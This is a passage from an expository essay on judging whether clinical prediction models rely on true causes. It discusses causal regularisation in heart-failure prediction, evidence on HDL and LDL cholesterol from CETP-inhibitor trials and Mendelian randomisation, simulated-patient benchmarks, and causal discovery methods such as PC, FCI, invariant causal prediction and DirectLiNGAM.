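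They compared three versions of logistic regression. In all three, training looks for a weight w_i for each code that keeps the prediction error low, plus a penalty that keeps the weights small. The ordinary version uses the L1 penalty, λ × Σ|w_i|, where λ sets how much the penalty matters. Every code pays the same price for a given weight, and codes that add little to the prediction end up with a weight of zero. The causally regularised version minimises

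prediction error + λ × Σ c_i|w_i|,

where c_i is the estimated probability that code i does not cause heart failure. A code that is probably a cause costs almost nothing to use. A code that is probably not a cause costs nearly the full price, so it gets a large weight only if it improves the prediction a lot. The third version makes a hard cut: it discards every code whose estimated probability of being a cause is below 50% and then fits an ordinary L1 model to the rest.

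The probabilities came from a "causality detector", a neural network that Bahadori and colleagues had trained on artificial pairs of variables, X and Y. For each pair, they knew whether X caused Y, Y caused X, a hidden variable caused both, or some combination of these. They generated the pairs by assuming that the distribution of a cause contains no information about how the cause produces its effect. For example, knowing how common diabetes is should not help someone work out how strongly it damages the heart. The detector learned to identify the type of relationship from the joint distribution of X and Y, and they then applied it to each code in the real records.

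The ordinary and causally regularised models both had an AUROC of 82.9% for heart failure, and the hard cut lowered it to 72.8%. Bahadori and colleagues also predicted death in intensive care, where both penalties gave an AUROC of 97.7% and the hard cut gave 95.2%. Label leakage may have inflated the intensive care figures because the codes came from the same stay.

A clinical expert reviewed a single list, without duplicates, of the 100 most influential factors from each method. The expert labelled each factor "causal" (1 point), "potentially causal" (0.5) or "not causal" (0), without knowing which method had produced it. The causally regularised model's factors had a higher average score than those of either alternative. So two models with the same AUROC relied on different variables, and the expert found one set more plausible as causes.

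### How good the detector has to be

Bahadori and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple case, which shows how much the method depends on its detector. Suppose the outcome follows

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + noise,

where X₁ causes Y, and X₂ does not but predicts Y because of a hidden confounder. The two inputs have the same scale and are uncorrelated with each other. The detector has an error of ε, meaning that it gives X₁ a probability of 1 − ε of being a cause and X₂ a probability of ε. The theorem gives the chance that the fitted model puts the larger weight on the true cause.

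It uses squared weights in the penalty, w² in place of |w|, because such a penalty simply divides each weight by a constant. Ordinary ridge regression, which penalises all squared weights equally, divides both by 1 + λ. The causal penalty divides the weight of X₁ by 1 + λε and the weight of X₂ by 1 + λ(1 − ε). With n patients and noise of standard deviation γ, the chance of ranking the cause first is

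Φ( (√n/γ) × [(1 + λ(1 − ε))β₁ − (1 + λε)β₂] / √[(1 + λε)² + (1 + λ(1 − ε))²] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For ridge regression the expression shortens to Φ( (√n/γ) × (β₁ − β₂)/√2 ).

Let β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 1.2, so the non-cause is the better predictor, and let λ = 1 and √n/γ = 10. Ridge regression gives 10 × (−0.2)/√2 = −1.41, and Φ(−1.41) is about 8%. With a detector error of 0.3, the causal penalty gives 10 × (1.7 − 1.56)/2.14 = 0.65, and Φ(0.65) is about 74%.

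| Method | Average weight of the cause | Average weight of the non-cause | Chance that the cause ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.50 | 0.60 | 8% |
| Causal penalty, detector error 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Causal penalty, detector error 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 74% |
| Causal penalty, perfect detector | 1.00 | 0.60 | over 99% |

A detector with an error of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, so it gives the penalty no useful information, and the chance that the cause ranks first drops back to 8%, the same as with ridge regression. With these numbers, the error has to be below about 0.36 for the cause to rank first more often than not. More data would not make up for a poor detector. With four times as many patients, the chance for ridge regression falls from 8% to about 0.2%, because the non-cause is the better predictor and a larger sample makes this clearer. With a detector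 error of 0.4, the chance falls from 35% to about 23%.

### What the clinician's labels can support

Bahadori and colleagues list the 30 codes that raised predicted risk most in their model, with the detector's probability that each is a cause. Some of these probabilities conflict with basic cardiology. Diseased heart valves overload the heart and are a well-known cause of heart failure, but the detector gave disorders of the mitral valve a probability of 0.03% and disorders of the aortic valve 0.12%. It gave morbid obesity 3% and an acute heart attack 25%. It gave higher probabilities to a nonspecific abnormal electrocardiogram, which is a test finding (94%), and to shortness of breath, which is a typical symptom of heart failure (55%).

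The valve disorders stayed in the model because they predicted heart failure well enough to outweigh the penalty on them. Bahadori and colleagues rightly present this as an advantage over the hard cut, which would have removed them. But because variables can stay for their predictive value, the clinician's favourable verdict on the list does not show that the detector works. The detector's scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the strength of each code's association with heart failure. Bahadori and colleagues consider this natural, since causes tend to correlate strongly with their effects, but a detector that partly measures association would also be expected to produce such a correlation.

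The 10-point drop in AUROC from the hard cut is ambiguous for the same reason. It could come from removing useful variables that are not causes, such as symptoms, or from mistakenly removing real causes, such as valve disease.

The labels have weaknesses too. Only one cardiologist assigned them, so nobody knows how far a second would have agreed. The half point for unsure factors also hides differences between lists. A list of 50 certain causes and 50 certain non-causes averages 0.5, and so does a list of 100 factors the clinician was unsure about. Some factors do not fit any of the three labels. For example, atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can both cause heart failure and result from it.

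A more basic problem is that the labels measure plausibility. The clinician judged whether a causal story made sense, without observing what happens to patients when a factor changes. The study's second task shows how easy it is to come up with such stories. The same expert rated combinations of diagnoses that another version of the method had proposed as joint causes, and the causal penalty raised their scores by up to 20%. One combination, which the paper presents as clinically meaningful, is a tear in the aorta, burns at several sites on the trunk and pain in the lower left abdomen. The accompanying explanation is that a torn aorta can cause abdominal pain and may occur in injuries that involve burns. Another combines metabolic syndrome, tuberculosis of the lung and a blood clot in the lung from pregnancy, although every heart-failure patient in the data was at least 40 years old at diagnosis.

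Still, expert labels are often the only option for a predictor with thousands of inputs. Nastl and Hardt also relied on background knowledge to group features when they compared predictors across settings. A clinician can quickly reject variables that cannot be causes, such as a routine check-up. But a label shows only that a variable fits current medical opinion, and doctors have mistaken a correlation for a cause before.

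### Two kinds of cholesterol

The blood carries cholesterol in several types of particle, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Heart attacks are more common in people with more LDL cholesterol and less common in those with more HDL cholesterol. *High-Density Lipoprotein Function and Dysfunction in Health and Disease* traces the HDL finding to the Framingham Heart Study, which followed 2,815 men and women for 12 years and found that low HDL cholesterol predicted coronary heart disease independently of other risk factors. Larger studies confirmed the association, and HDL cholesterol became known as "good cholesterol". A cardiologist filling in Bahadori and colleagues' list in the 1990s might well have labelled low HDL cholesterol "causal".

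That label would have been right for LDL cholesterol. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) reports that lowering LDL cholesterol with drugs reduces the risk of heart attack and ischaemic stroke by around a quarter for each 1 mmol/l (about 40 mg/dl) after the first year. Drugs that act in different ways produce this benefit. Statins and PCSK9 inhibitors increase the number of receptors that the liver uses to take up LDL, while ezetimibe blocks the absorption of cholesterol in the gut (*Lipoprotein signatures of cholesteryl ester transfer protein and HMG-CoA reductase inhibition*). A side effect of one drug could mimic a benefit of lower LDL, but unrelated drugs are unlikely to all share such a side effect.

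Drug companies tried to do the same for HDL with CETP inhibitors, which block a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into other particles, including LDL. Four reached large randomised trials, which Armitage and colleagues compare. Apolipoprotein B, shown in the table, is a protein on LDL and related particles, so a fall means fewer of these particles. The hazard ratio is the rate of cardiovascular events with the drug divided by the rate with placebo, and the range after it is the 95% confidence interval.

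| Drug | Patients | HDL cholesterol | Apolipoprotein B | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +70% | −15% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +27% | no change | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +132% | −19% | 1.01 (0.92–1.11) |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | −18% | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

Anacetrapib, the only one that helped, raised HDL cholesterol by 42 mg/dl, from about 40. In observational studies, 15 mg/dl more HDL cholesterol is associated with a 22% lower risk of coronary disease. If that association were entirely causal, an increase of 42 mg/dl should lower the risk by about 50%. Armitage and colleagues assume that a trial of a few years could show only half of such an effect, but even half is far more than the observed 9%. Anacetrapib also lowered LDL cholesterol by 0.28 mmol/l, according to the most accurate measurement. At a risk reduction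 of a quarter per mmol/l, that should lower the risk by about 8%, close to the observed 9%. The fall in LDL cholesterol is therefore enough to explain the benefit, and the doubling of HDL cholesterol seems to have added little.

The dalcetrapib trial is the cleanest test because the drug raised HDL cholesterol without changing LDL. Armitage and colleagues calculate that the drug should have lowered risk by about 11% if HDL cholesterol were protective, but the trial's confidence interval excludes any reduction above 7%. They still call the trial inconclusive because it ended early and its patients had recently had an acute coronary event, so changes in blood lipids may have had less effect on their later outcomes.

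Drug trials can be poor evidence about a variable's effects because a drug may also act in other ways. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol, and more patients died on it than on placebo (93 against 59), but it also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mmHg, apparently through a hormone unrelated to CETP. The intervention do(HDL = high) could change blood pressure only through HDL cholesterol, whereas the drug changed it by a separate route. Because the trial was randomised, the extra deaths can be attributed to the drug, but not necessarily to the rise in HDL cholesterol.

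NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), which is developing the newest CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, describes it as a drug for lowering LDL cholesterol and no longer promotes it as a way to raise HDL. The drug's cardiovascular outcomes trial was still running in January 2026.

### Genes as a natural trial

Mendelian randomisation uses inherited differences between people in place of a drug trial. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. If one version of the gene raises HDL cholesterol, the people who inherit it have in effect been randomly assigned to a lifetime of higher HDL. Diet, wealth and early heart disease can all affect a cholesterol measurement in middle age, but they cannot affect which version a person inherits. Researchers can therefore compare how often people with and without that version have heart attacks.

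Voight and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, first used a variant in the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. They compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not. *CANHEART* reports that, based on the usual association between HDL cholesterol and heart attacks, carriers' extra HDL cholesterol should have reduced their odds of a heart attack by 13%, but the measured odds ratio was 0.99 (0.88–1.11), a reduction of 1%.

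*High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* describes a second analysis, which combined 14 common variants that affect HDL cholesterol into a score and tested it on 12,482 heart-attack patients and 41,331 others. Voight and colleagues did a similar analysis for LDL cholesterol. The table shows the odds ratio of a heart attack for a rise of one standard deviation in HDL or LDL cholesterol.

| Marker | Observational studies | Genetic score |
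|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |
| LDL cholesterol | 1.54 (1.45–1.63) | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |

The contrast is consistent with the drug trials. For LDL cholesterol, the genetic effect is larger than the observational one, possibly because a variant acts from birth whereas a blood test measures cholesterol on a single day. *Lifelong Reduction of LDL-Cholesterol Related to a Common Variant* (Linsel-Nitschke, Götz and colleagues, 2008) likewise found that carriers of an LDL-receptor gene variant that lowers LDL cholesterol had less coronary disease.

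The genetic evidence on HDL is less precise than its reputation suggests. Both confidence intervals only narrowly exclude the expected value. The lower limit was 0.88 against an expected 0.87 for the single variant, and 0.68 against an expected 0.62 for the score. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reviews a similarly imprecise study of mutations in another gene, ABCA1. Carriers had 17 mg/dl less HDL cholesterol, a difference associated with a hazard ratio of 1.70 for heart disease in observational data. Their odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.62. Together, these studies make it unlikely that the whole association between HDL and heart disease is causal, but a modest protective effect remains possible.

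Mendelian randomisation also requires that the variant affect the disease only through the marker in question, which is often not the case. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* points out that many variants affect several blood lipids at once, and it counts the lower coronary risk of people with less active CETP as evidence that HDL is protective. But in Europeans, these CETP variants usually lower LDL cholesterol as well as raise HDL. Armitage and colleagues describe a study of 151,217 people in China, where the variants raised HDL cholesterol without lowering LDL, and people with higher genetic scores had no clear reduction in cardiovascular events (odds ratio 0.97, 0.91–1.04).

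The answer also depends on how one defines the variable. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* reviews Mendelian randomisation studies suggesting that the size and contents of HDL particles affect the risk. In one, more cholesterol in medium-sized HDL particles was associated with a lower risk, and more cholesterol in large ones with a higher risk. A standard blood test adds the two together, so the "HDL cholesterol" value a predictor receives may not be a cause even if some property of HDL particles is.

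### When genes and trials disagree

Genetic evidence and trials do not always agree as they do in the cholesterol example, where their agreement is what makes the case persuasive. Lipoprotein(a) is a particle similar to LDL, and its level in the blood is mostly inherited. Human genetics had long supported it as a cause of cardiovascular disease (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). In November 2026, researchers presented the first outcomes trial of a drug designed to lower it, pelacarsen, in 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease and high levels of the particle. The drug lowered lipoprotein(a) by an average of 78% but did not significantly reduce cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent procedures taken together (American Heart Association, 2026, *Lp(a) HORIZON trial*).

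The genetic studies could still be right. The variants act over a whole life, including the decades in which arteries become diseased, whereas the trial treated people who were already ill. The drug may also have an unknown harmful effect, or the benefit may have been too small for the trial to detect. But anyone grading a predictor that uses lipoprotein(a) has to decide whether a variable counts as causal if it contributed to a patient's disease thirty years ago but lowering it now would do little.

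A bigger practical limit is that trials and genetic studies can cover only some variables. Nobody can randomise patients to kidney failure or to an age of 70, and Mendelian randomisation needs a genetic variant known to shift the variable, which doesn't exist for the hour at which a nurse draws blood. Neither kind of evidence is likely to exist for most of the 17,081 codes in the heart-failure data, and a missing trial is not evidence that a variable has no effect. Trials and genetic studies are therefore most useful for checking a few important inputs, such as cholesterol or blood pressure, and for testing how far an expert's labels can be trusted on variables that have both a label and trial or genetic evidence.

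### Simulated patients

Researchers who write a causal graph and generate simulated patients from it know every cause by construction. The best-known medical example is ALARM ("A Logical Alarm Reduction Mechanism"), which Beinlich and colleagues published in 1989 as a system for monitoring patients in intensive care. Medical experts drew the graph, which has 37 variables and 46 arrows (catnet documentation, *The ALARM network*). The variables are 8 diagnoses, 16 findings and 13 intermediate variables (NOTEARGIS, *The ALARM network*). The network also specifies the probability of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes, so a computer can generate a patient by sampling the variables without causes first and then following the arrows.

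Part of the graph, in the version from the software package bnlearn, looks like this:

central venous pressure ← filling volume of the left ventricle → wedge pressure

Doctors measure central venous pressure with a catheter near the heart and wedge pressure with a catheter in an artery of the lung. In the simulation, neither pressure affects the other, and they correlate because both depend on how much blood fills the left ventricle. If the outcome is a high wedge pressure, central venous pressure is a spurious variable. A predictor that receives both the filling volume and the central venous pressure should learn to ignore the central venous pressure. If it doesn't, we can be certain that it has made an error, whereas no expert label or drug trial could give us that certainty for a real patient.

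The simulation gives a clear answer only because its builders left out the several ways the circulation links the two pressures in a real body. Each variable has two to four levels, such as low, normal and high. MaRDI's *ALARM (A Logical Alarm Reduction Mechanism)* (1989) describes the standard collection of 20,000 simulated patients as static, so the data don't show how illness develops over time. The simulation also leaves out doctors' decisions about testing.

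*Neuropathic Pain Diagnosis Simulator for Causal Discovery Algorithm Evaluation* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger simulator and compares it with real records. Neuropathic pain comes from nerve damage. The simulator's graph has 222 variables in three layers: 27 injuries (mostly to the discs and ligaments of the spine), 52 kinds of nerve-root damage and 143 symptoms. Its 770 arrows run only from injuries to nerve-root damage and from nerve-root damage to symptoms. For instance, an injury between two vertebrae in the neck can damage the nerve roots on both sides, and damage to the left root then causes pain in the left shoulder and arm.

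Tu and colleagues took the arrows from medical knowledge and estimated the probabilities from the records of 141 patients. That was too few to estimate how likely a symptom is for every combination of causes, so they devised a shortcut. When several causes are present, the simulator uses the probability for the strongest one. Suppose damage to one nerve root causes knee pain in 40% of patients and damage to another in 60%. A simulated patient with both has a 60% chance of knee pain, rather than the 76% expected if the two acted independently.

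To test realism, Tu and colleagues mixed 50 simulated records with 50 real ones and asked a physician, who didn't know which were which, to rate each from 1 (unlikely to be a real patient) to 4 (a typical patient). They conclude that the physician could not tell the two apart. But fewer of the simulated records than the real ones looked unlikely, perhaps because real records have missing and mistaken entries. A realistic record is also weak evidence that the graph's arrows are right, since different graphs can produce the same combinations of symptoms.

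Tu and colleagues also ran PC, an algorithm that tries to recover a causal graph from correlations, on the 141 real records and on 141 simulated ones. On the simulated records, 43% of the links it proposed were in the expert graph, compared with 19% on the real records. For a second algorithm, GES, the figures were 38% and 20%. Both algorithms found only a few percent of the expert graph's links in either dataset. They suggest that the simulated data were easier because they contain no hidden confounders, such as the patient's age and occupation.

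Another possible reason is that the expert graph, which is correct by definition for the simulated patients, may be incomplete for the real ones. If so, some of the links counted as errors were real. The graph leaves out tumours and diabetes, which can also damage nerves, on the grounds that they are rare causes in primary care, but the 141 records came from a specialised hospital department.

Researchers can add some of the difficulties of real records to simulated data. Tu and colleagues added occupation as a hidden common cause of several injuries, removed simulated patients who lacked certain kinds of nerve damage, as if they had never gone to hospital, and deleted values at random or according to a pattern. Because the true causes in the simulation are known, researchers can see which kinds of problem make a method fail. But they also choose how strong each problem is, so a method that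 copes with the simulated confounding may still fail on the confounding in hospital data. Failure on simulated data is more informative, because if a method picks the wrong variables when the graph is known and nothing is hidden, there is little reason to trust what it finds in real records.

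## Can observational health data show which variables are causes?

When no trial or genetic study covers a variable, researchers have tried to infer from health records whether it is a cause. They have used algorithms such as PC, which did poorly on the neuropathic pain data. Such algorithms need more than the association between a variable and the outcome, because different causes can produce the same association.

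### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 elderly patients, half of whom take sleeping pills. Over a year, 30% of the patients who take the pills fall, compared with 10% of the others.

The pills may make people unsteady, or they may be harmless and the falls may be due to frailty, which is not in the records. Suppose half of the patients are frail, and 40% of frail patients fall while nobody else does. Frail people also sleep badly, so 75% of the patients who take pills are frail, compared with 25% of the others. This gives the same fall rates, 30% for patients who take pills (75% of 40%) and 10% for the others (25% of 40%).

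| | Pills cause falls | Frailty causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Fall rate with pills | 30% | 30% |
| Fall rate without pills | 10% | 10% |
| AUROC of a predictor that uses only pills | 66% | 66% |
| Fall rate if everyone stopped taking pills | 10% | 20% |

The two worlds differ only in the last row, which describes something that has not happened. The AUROC is the same in both because it depends only on the recorded data, and adding records from a million more patients would not show which world we are in.

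Without an assumption about which world is real, we can learn very little about that row from the records. They show that 10% of the patients without pills fall, but not how many of the pill takers would fall if they stopped. It could be none or all of them, so the overall fall rate with nobody taking pills could be anything from 5% to 55%.

A well-chosen regression model may not be enough to identify causes from observational data. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) proves that two causal models can produce the same distribution of data but have different direct causes of the outcome, even when the regression formula for the outcome given its causes is correct in both.

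### Searching for conditional independence

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, looks for clues in the other recorded variables. The smoking example from the beginning is a good way to follow the steps, which *Causal discovery in high-dimensional, multicollinear datasets* describes. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that are independent. It then repeats the tests while holding one neighbouring variable constant, then two, and so on. Stained fingers and lung cancer are correlated, but not among people who smoke equally much, so PC removes their link. Two more links disappear in the same way, which leaves

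stained fingers — smoking — lung cancer — shadow on the X-ray

without any arrowheads.

PC draws its first arrows by finding colliders. In the earlier hospital example, pneumonia and broken legs were unrelated in the town but correlated among admitted patients. Among three variables with two links, only a collider produces this pattern, so PC draws arrows from both conditions to admission. The smoking chain has no collider, so PC cannot draw any arrows in it. Four graphs fit the data equally well, including one in which the shadow causes the cancer and the cancer causes smoking. Researchers call such a group of graphs a Markov equivalence class.

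PC could orient some of these links if the data also recorded another cause of cancer, such as exposure to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes. Suppose radon exposure is unrelated to smoking. The two are then independent overall but correlated among cancer patients, so PC draws smoking → lung cancer ← radon. It can also draw an arrow from cancer to the shadow, because the opposite arrow would create a collider that is inconsistent with the data. PC still can't orient the link between stains and smoking.

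*Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data* lists the assumptions behind such a search. Under the causal Markov assumption, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are known. Faithfulness means the data contain no other independencies, such as those that arise when two causal influences cancel out. Causal sufficiency means no hidden variable causes two of the recorded ones. PC also assumes the graph has no loops.

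Medical care can violate faithfulness because doctors treat sicker patients more. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, give a set of equations that fits this situation if one reads the variables as severity, drug dose and organ damage:

dose = severity + random variation

damage = 2 × severity − dose + random variation

Severity and the two random terms are independent and have equal variance. Each unit of the drug prevents one unit of damage, but sicker patients get more of the drug, and the two effects cancel exactly, leaving dose and damage uncorrelated. If PC tests correlations, it removes the link between dose and damage in the first round. Because it removed the link without holding severity constant, it then treats severity as a collider and draws dose → severity ← damage. The resulting graph wrongly shows the drug causing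 severe illness and having no effect on damage.

Exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a small dataset a near cancellation can have the same effect. Kugler and colleagues point out that faithfulness cannot be tested and argue that researchers treat it as a basic assumption more by convention than on principle.

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) is an algorithm related to PC that allows for hidden common causes. Its output has several kinds of arrow. X → Y means that X causes Y, possibly indirectly. X ↔ Y means that a hidden factor causes both and neither causes the other. X o→ Y means that Y does not cause X, but X may or may not cause Y.

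With only pills and falls in the data, FCI could not tell whether pills cause falls or frailty explains the link. *Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes the pattern it would need, a Y structure, in which two unrelated variables both influence X, and X influences Y. Suppose the records also show how readily each patient's doctor prescribes pills and whether the patient's insurer pays for them, and that neither is related to frailty. If pills cause falls, patients whose doctors prescribe readily will fall more often, but among pill takers the choice of doctor will make no difference to how often they fall. If frailty is the cause, patients whose doctors prescribe readily will fall no more often than others. But among pill takers, those with reluctant doctors will fall more, because reluctant doctors give pills mainly to patients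 who sleep very badly, and these patients tend to be frail. The insurance data helps to establish that the doctor and insurer influence pill use, rather than the reverse.

### An answer key for Alzheimer's disease

Shen and colleagues tested FCI on data from 1,008 participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). The variables were age, sex, education, the gene variant APOE4, the diagnosis and three biological markers: amyloid protein, tau protein and the brain's use of glucose. They checked its results against a graph of eight arrows taken from the medical literature, in which, for example, APOE4 affects amyloid, amyloid affects tau, and tau affects the diagnosis.

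They also tested FGES, a faster version of the GES algorithm used in the neuropathic pain study. Both algorithms add and remove arrows to improve the graph's fit to the data. In the table, precision is the share of an algorithm's links that matched the key, and recall is the share of the key's links that the algorithm found. A link without a direction counted as a match.

| Information given to the algorithm | FCI: precision, recall | FGES: precision, recall |
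|---|---|---|
| Data only | 24%, 46% | 44%, 60% |
| Data and a ban on impossible arrows, such as from a biological marker to age | 42%, 55% | 71%, 68% |

A precision of 24% is close to what guessing would achieve. The algorithms treated one and two copies of APOE4 as separate variables, giving nine variables and 36 possible links. Eight of these links are in the key, so links drawn at random would match it about 22% of the time, ignoring direction. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on simulated data, scoring each estimated graph against a random graph with the same number of links.

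Without background knowledge, FCI produced a graph in which brain amyloid caused a person to inherit two copies of APOE4. Some errors also led to others. In some resampled versions of the data, a test wrongly found APOE4 and glucose use to be independent, which led to a false collider at tau. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns of the same weakness in PC, where a single incorrect test can affect the whole graph.

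The best result came from using data on the 266 participants who had a second visit after two years and banning arrows that ran backwards in time. Only one of the arrows that FGES found consistently was wrong. This is evidence that such algorithms can recover known relationships when researchers rule out many wrong answers in advance.

However, the answer key is less independent than it seems. Two of its arrows, from tau and glucose use to the diagnosis, are justified by findings that these markers are the strongest predictors of cognitive decline, which is evidence of association. One of the studies cited for these findings also used ADNI participants. Shen and colleagues also cite the key's close match with FGES's output as a reason to trust the key, which is circular because they use the same key to evaluate FGES.

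*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to PIMA, a diabetes dataset. It runs PC, FCI and other methods but does not treat the arrow directions from FCI as reliable. It also presents a separate graph that keeps an arrow only if biological or epidemiological evidence makes it plausible. This may be a sensible way to plan an analysis, but the graph cannot show that the data reveal causes, because its arrows were selected using prior knowledge.

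### Looking for relations that stay the same

Suppose a second hospital has the same share of frail patients as the first but gives sleeping pills to 80% of its patients, including all the frail ones. The two worlds now produce different data.

| | Fall rate with pills | Fall rate without pills | Overall fall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, either world | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Second hospital, if pills cause falls | 30% | 10% | 26% |
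| Second hospital, if frailty causes both | 25% | 0% | 20% |

If pills cause falls, the fall rates with and without pills are the same at both hospitals. If frailty causes the falls instead, those rates differ between the hospitals, because the second hospital also gives pills to many patients who are not frail.

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced, is a general version of this comparison:

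1. List every possible set of variables, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether its relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. For the empty set, this means testing whether the outcome itself has the same distribution everywhere.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

In the world where pills cause falls, the empty set fails and the set containing pills passes, so the method reports pills. In the other world, the empty set passes and the method reports no variables.

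The last step protects against false claims because, if the set of true causes passes, any variable that appears in every passing set must be a true cause. If the tests wrongly reject a stable relation at most 5% of the time, the method reports no false causes at least 95% of the time. Researchers do not need to know what differs between the environments, but the environment must affect the outcome only through the recorded causes. If the second hospital also had more frail patients, neither set would pass, and the method would report no causes even with plenty of data.

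With data from only one environment, the empty set of variables always passes the invariance test, so the method identifies no causes. The same problem arises when the hospitals are too similar. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) explains that true causes have a stable relation to the outcome, but that this stability is usually not enough to identify them without very many environments or further assumptions.

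Kook and colleagues extended invariant causal prediction to outcomes such as survival times and applied it to SUPPORT2, a dataset of 9,105 critically ill adults, of whom 68% died during follow-up. They grouped patients into environments by their number of other illnesses. In an ordinary regression, every variable except race helped to predict survival, but the predictions were not stable across environments. Invariant causal prediction selected only age and cancer.

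Both are believable causes of earlier death, but Kook and colleagues had no list of true causes to check them against. They also explain that, with their choice of environment, no set of variables should pass if any unrecorded illness directly caused death, so the output should be empty. The patients had up to nine other illnesses and the data named only a few, so it is hard to believe that none of the rest shortened anyone's life. The test more likely missed their effect, in which case the 95% guarantee does not apply.

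Empty outputs are common. Kook and colleagues tried the method on roughly ten real datasets and often found that either every set passed or none did. Nastl and Hardt also found that causal algorithms rarely returned any cause. An empty output doesn't help someone check a predictor, even though it isn't wrong.

### Asymmetries between cause and effect

Other methods try to work out which of two variables causes the other using data on those two alone. DirectLiNGAM assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, that the noise is not normally distributed, and that there are no hidden common causes.

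For example, suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + noise, where the noise is also −1 or 1. Predicting Y from X leaves an error of −1 or 1 that is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which is exactly right when Y is 2 or −2 but off by 1 when Y is 0. This error depends on Y, which shows that Y is not the cause. If X and the noise were both normally distributed, the errors would be independent in both directions and could not be used to tell which variable is the cause.

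Kugler and colleagues compared two algorithms, DirectLiNGAM and FLOP, on simulated graphs of 50 variables. FLOP searches by improving a graph's fit to the data. DirectLiNGAM did better on long chains without colliders, where FLOP found the links but had to choose their directions at random. FLOP did better on random graphs, even though the data satisfied DirectLiNGAM's assumptions.

Simulations can make a method look good for the wrong reason. In commonly used simulations, variables further along a causal chain tend to vary more because each step adds noise. An algorithm can therefore score well just by sorting the variables by variance. In a health record, that order could change if someone recorded weight in grams instead of kilograms.

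*Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction*, by Yina Hou and colleagues, applied DirectLiNGAM to real patient data from All of Us, a US research programme. The data covered 4,799 patients with heart failure and 2,534 without cardiovascular disease. The study compared DirectLiNGAM with NOTEARS-MLP, which uses neural networks to predict each variable from the others and penalises graphs that contain loops.

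The two methods disagreed even about age, which NOTEARS-MLP ranked as the strongest cause of heart failure and DirectLiNGAM ranked as the strongest effect. Of the 22 variables that appear in both graphs, 9 are causes in one and effects in the other. If both methods had assigned the two roles at random with equal probability, they would disagree on about 11.

Hou and colleagues concluded that NOTEARS-MLP was the more accurate method, citing standard medical knowledge that age is a leading cause of heart disease. But the direction of that relationship is clear without an algorithm, since heart failure does not make people older, and one such fact cannot validate the other 22 variables in the NOTEARS-MLP graph. The paper also describes weight in the DirectLiNGAM graph inconsistently, as an effect in the discussion but as the second strongest cause in the table.

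A more serious problem is how the study handled the diagnosis. Both methods need continuous variables, so Hou and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no diagnosis with a score between 0 and 1. The score came from a neural network they trained to predict heart failure from the same 33 clinical variables. They then dropped every patient the network misclassified.

We therefore know that the 33 variables determine this score and that it has no effect on any of them. A correct graph of these data would contain no effects of the score, but the NOTEARS-MLP graph contained 11 and the DirectLiNGAM graph 17. Because the graphs describe the output of a predictor, comparing them with the variables that are important to another predictor is partly circular. In the NOTEARS-MLP graph, a variable's importance to that second predictor had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its strength as a cause and 0.90 with its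 strength as an effect. Even if we accept the graph, we cannot use importance to tell causes from effects, as the paper acknowledges.

### Training a predictor on the output of FCI

*Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) uses causal discovery to change which variables a predictor relies on. The method runs FCI on the training data to make a list of approved variables, then trains the predictor with a penalty for using any others. For each patient and each variable not on the list, the penalty is the variable's value times the rate at which the output changes with it, ignoring the sign. The strength of the penalty is adjustable, as in Bahadori and colleagues' method.

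The list includes variables that FCI connects to the outcome by a double-headed arrow, X ↔ Y, even though this arrow means X is not a cause. Bhasker and colleagues keep these variables because they can stand in for the hidden factor. So a predictor that passes this filter relies on variables that may be useful and stable but are not necessarily causes.

They tested the method on simulated patients with two causes of the outcome, a symptom of it, a spurious variable and pure noise. The spurious variable correlated with the outcome in the training data but not in the test data. With the penalty, a neural network relied mainly on the two causes. Without it, the same kind of network gave more weight to the spurious variable and the symptom. Both networks had an F1 score of 0.81 on the test data. The F1 score combines the share of ill patients found with the share of alarms that are correct, and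 is 1 for a perfect predictor.

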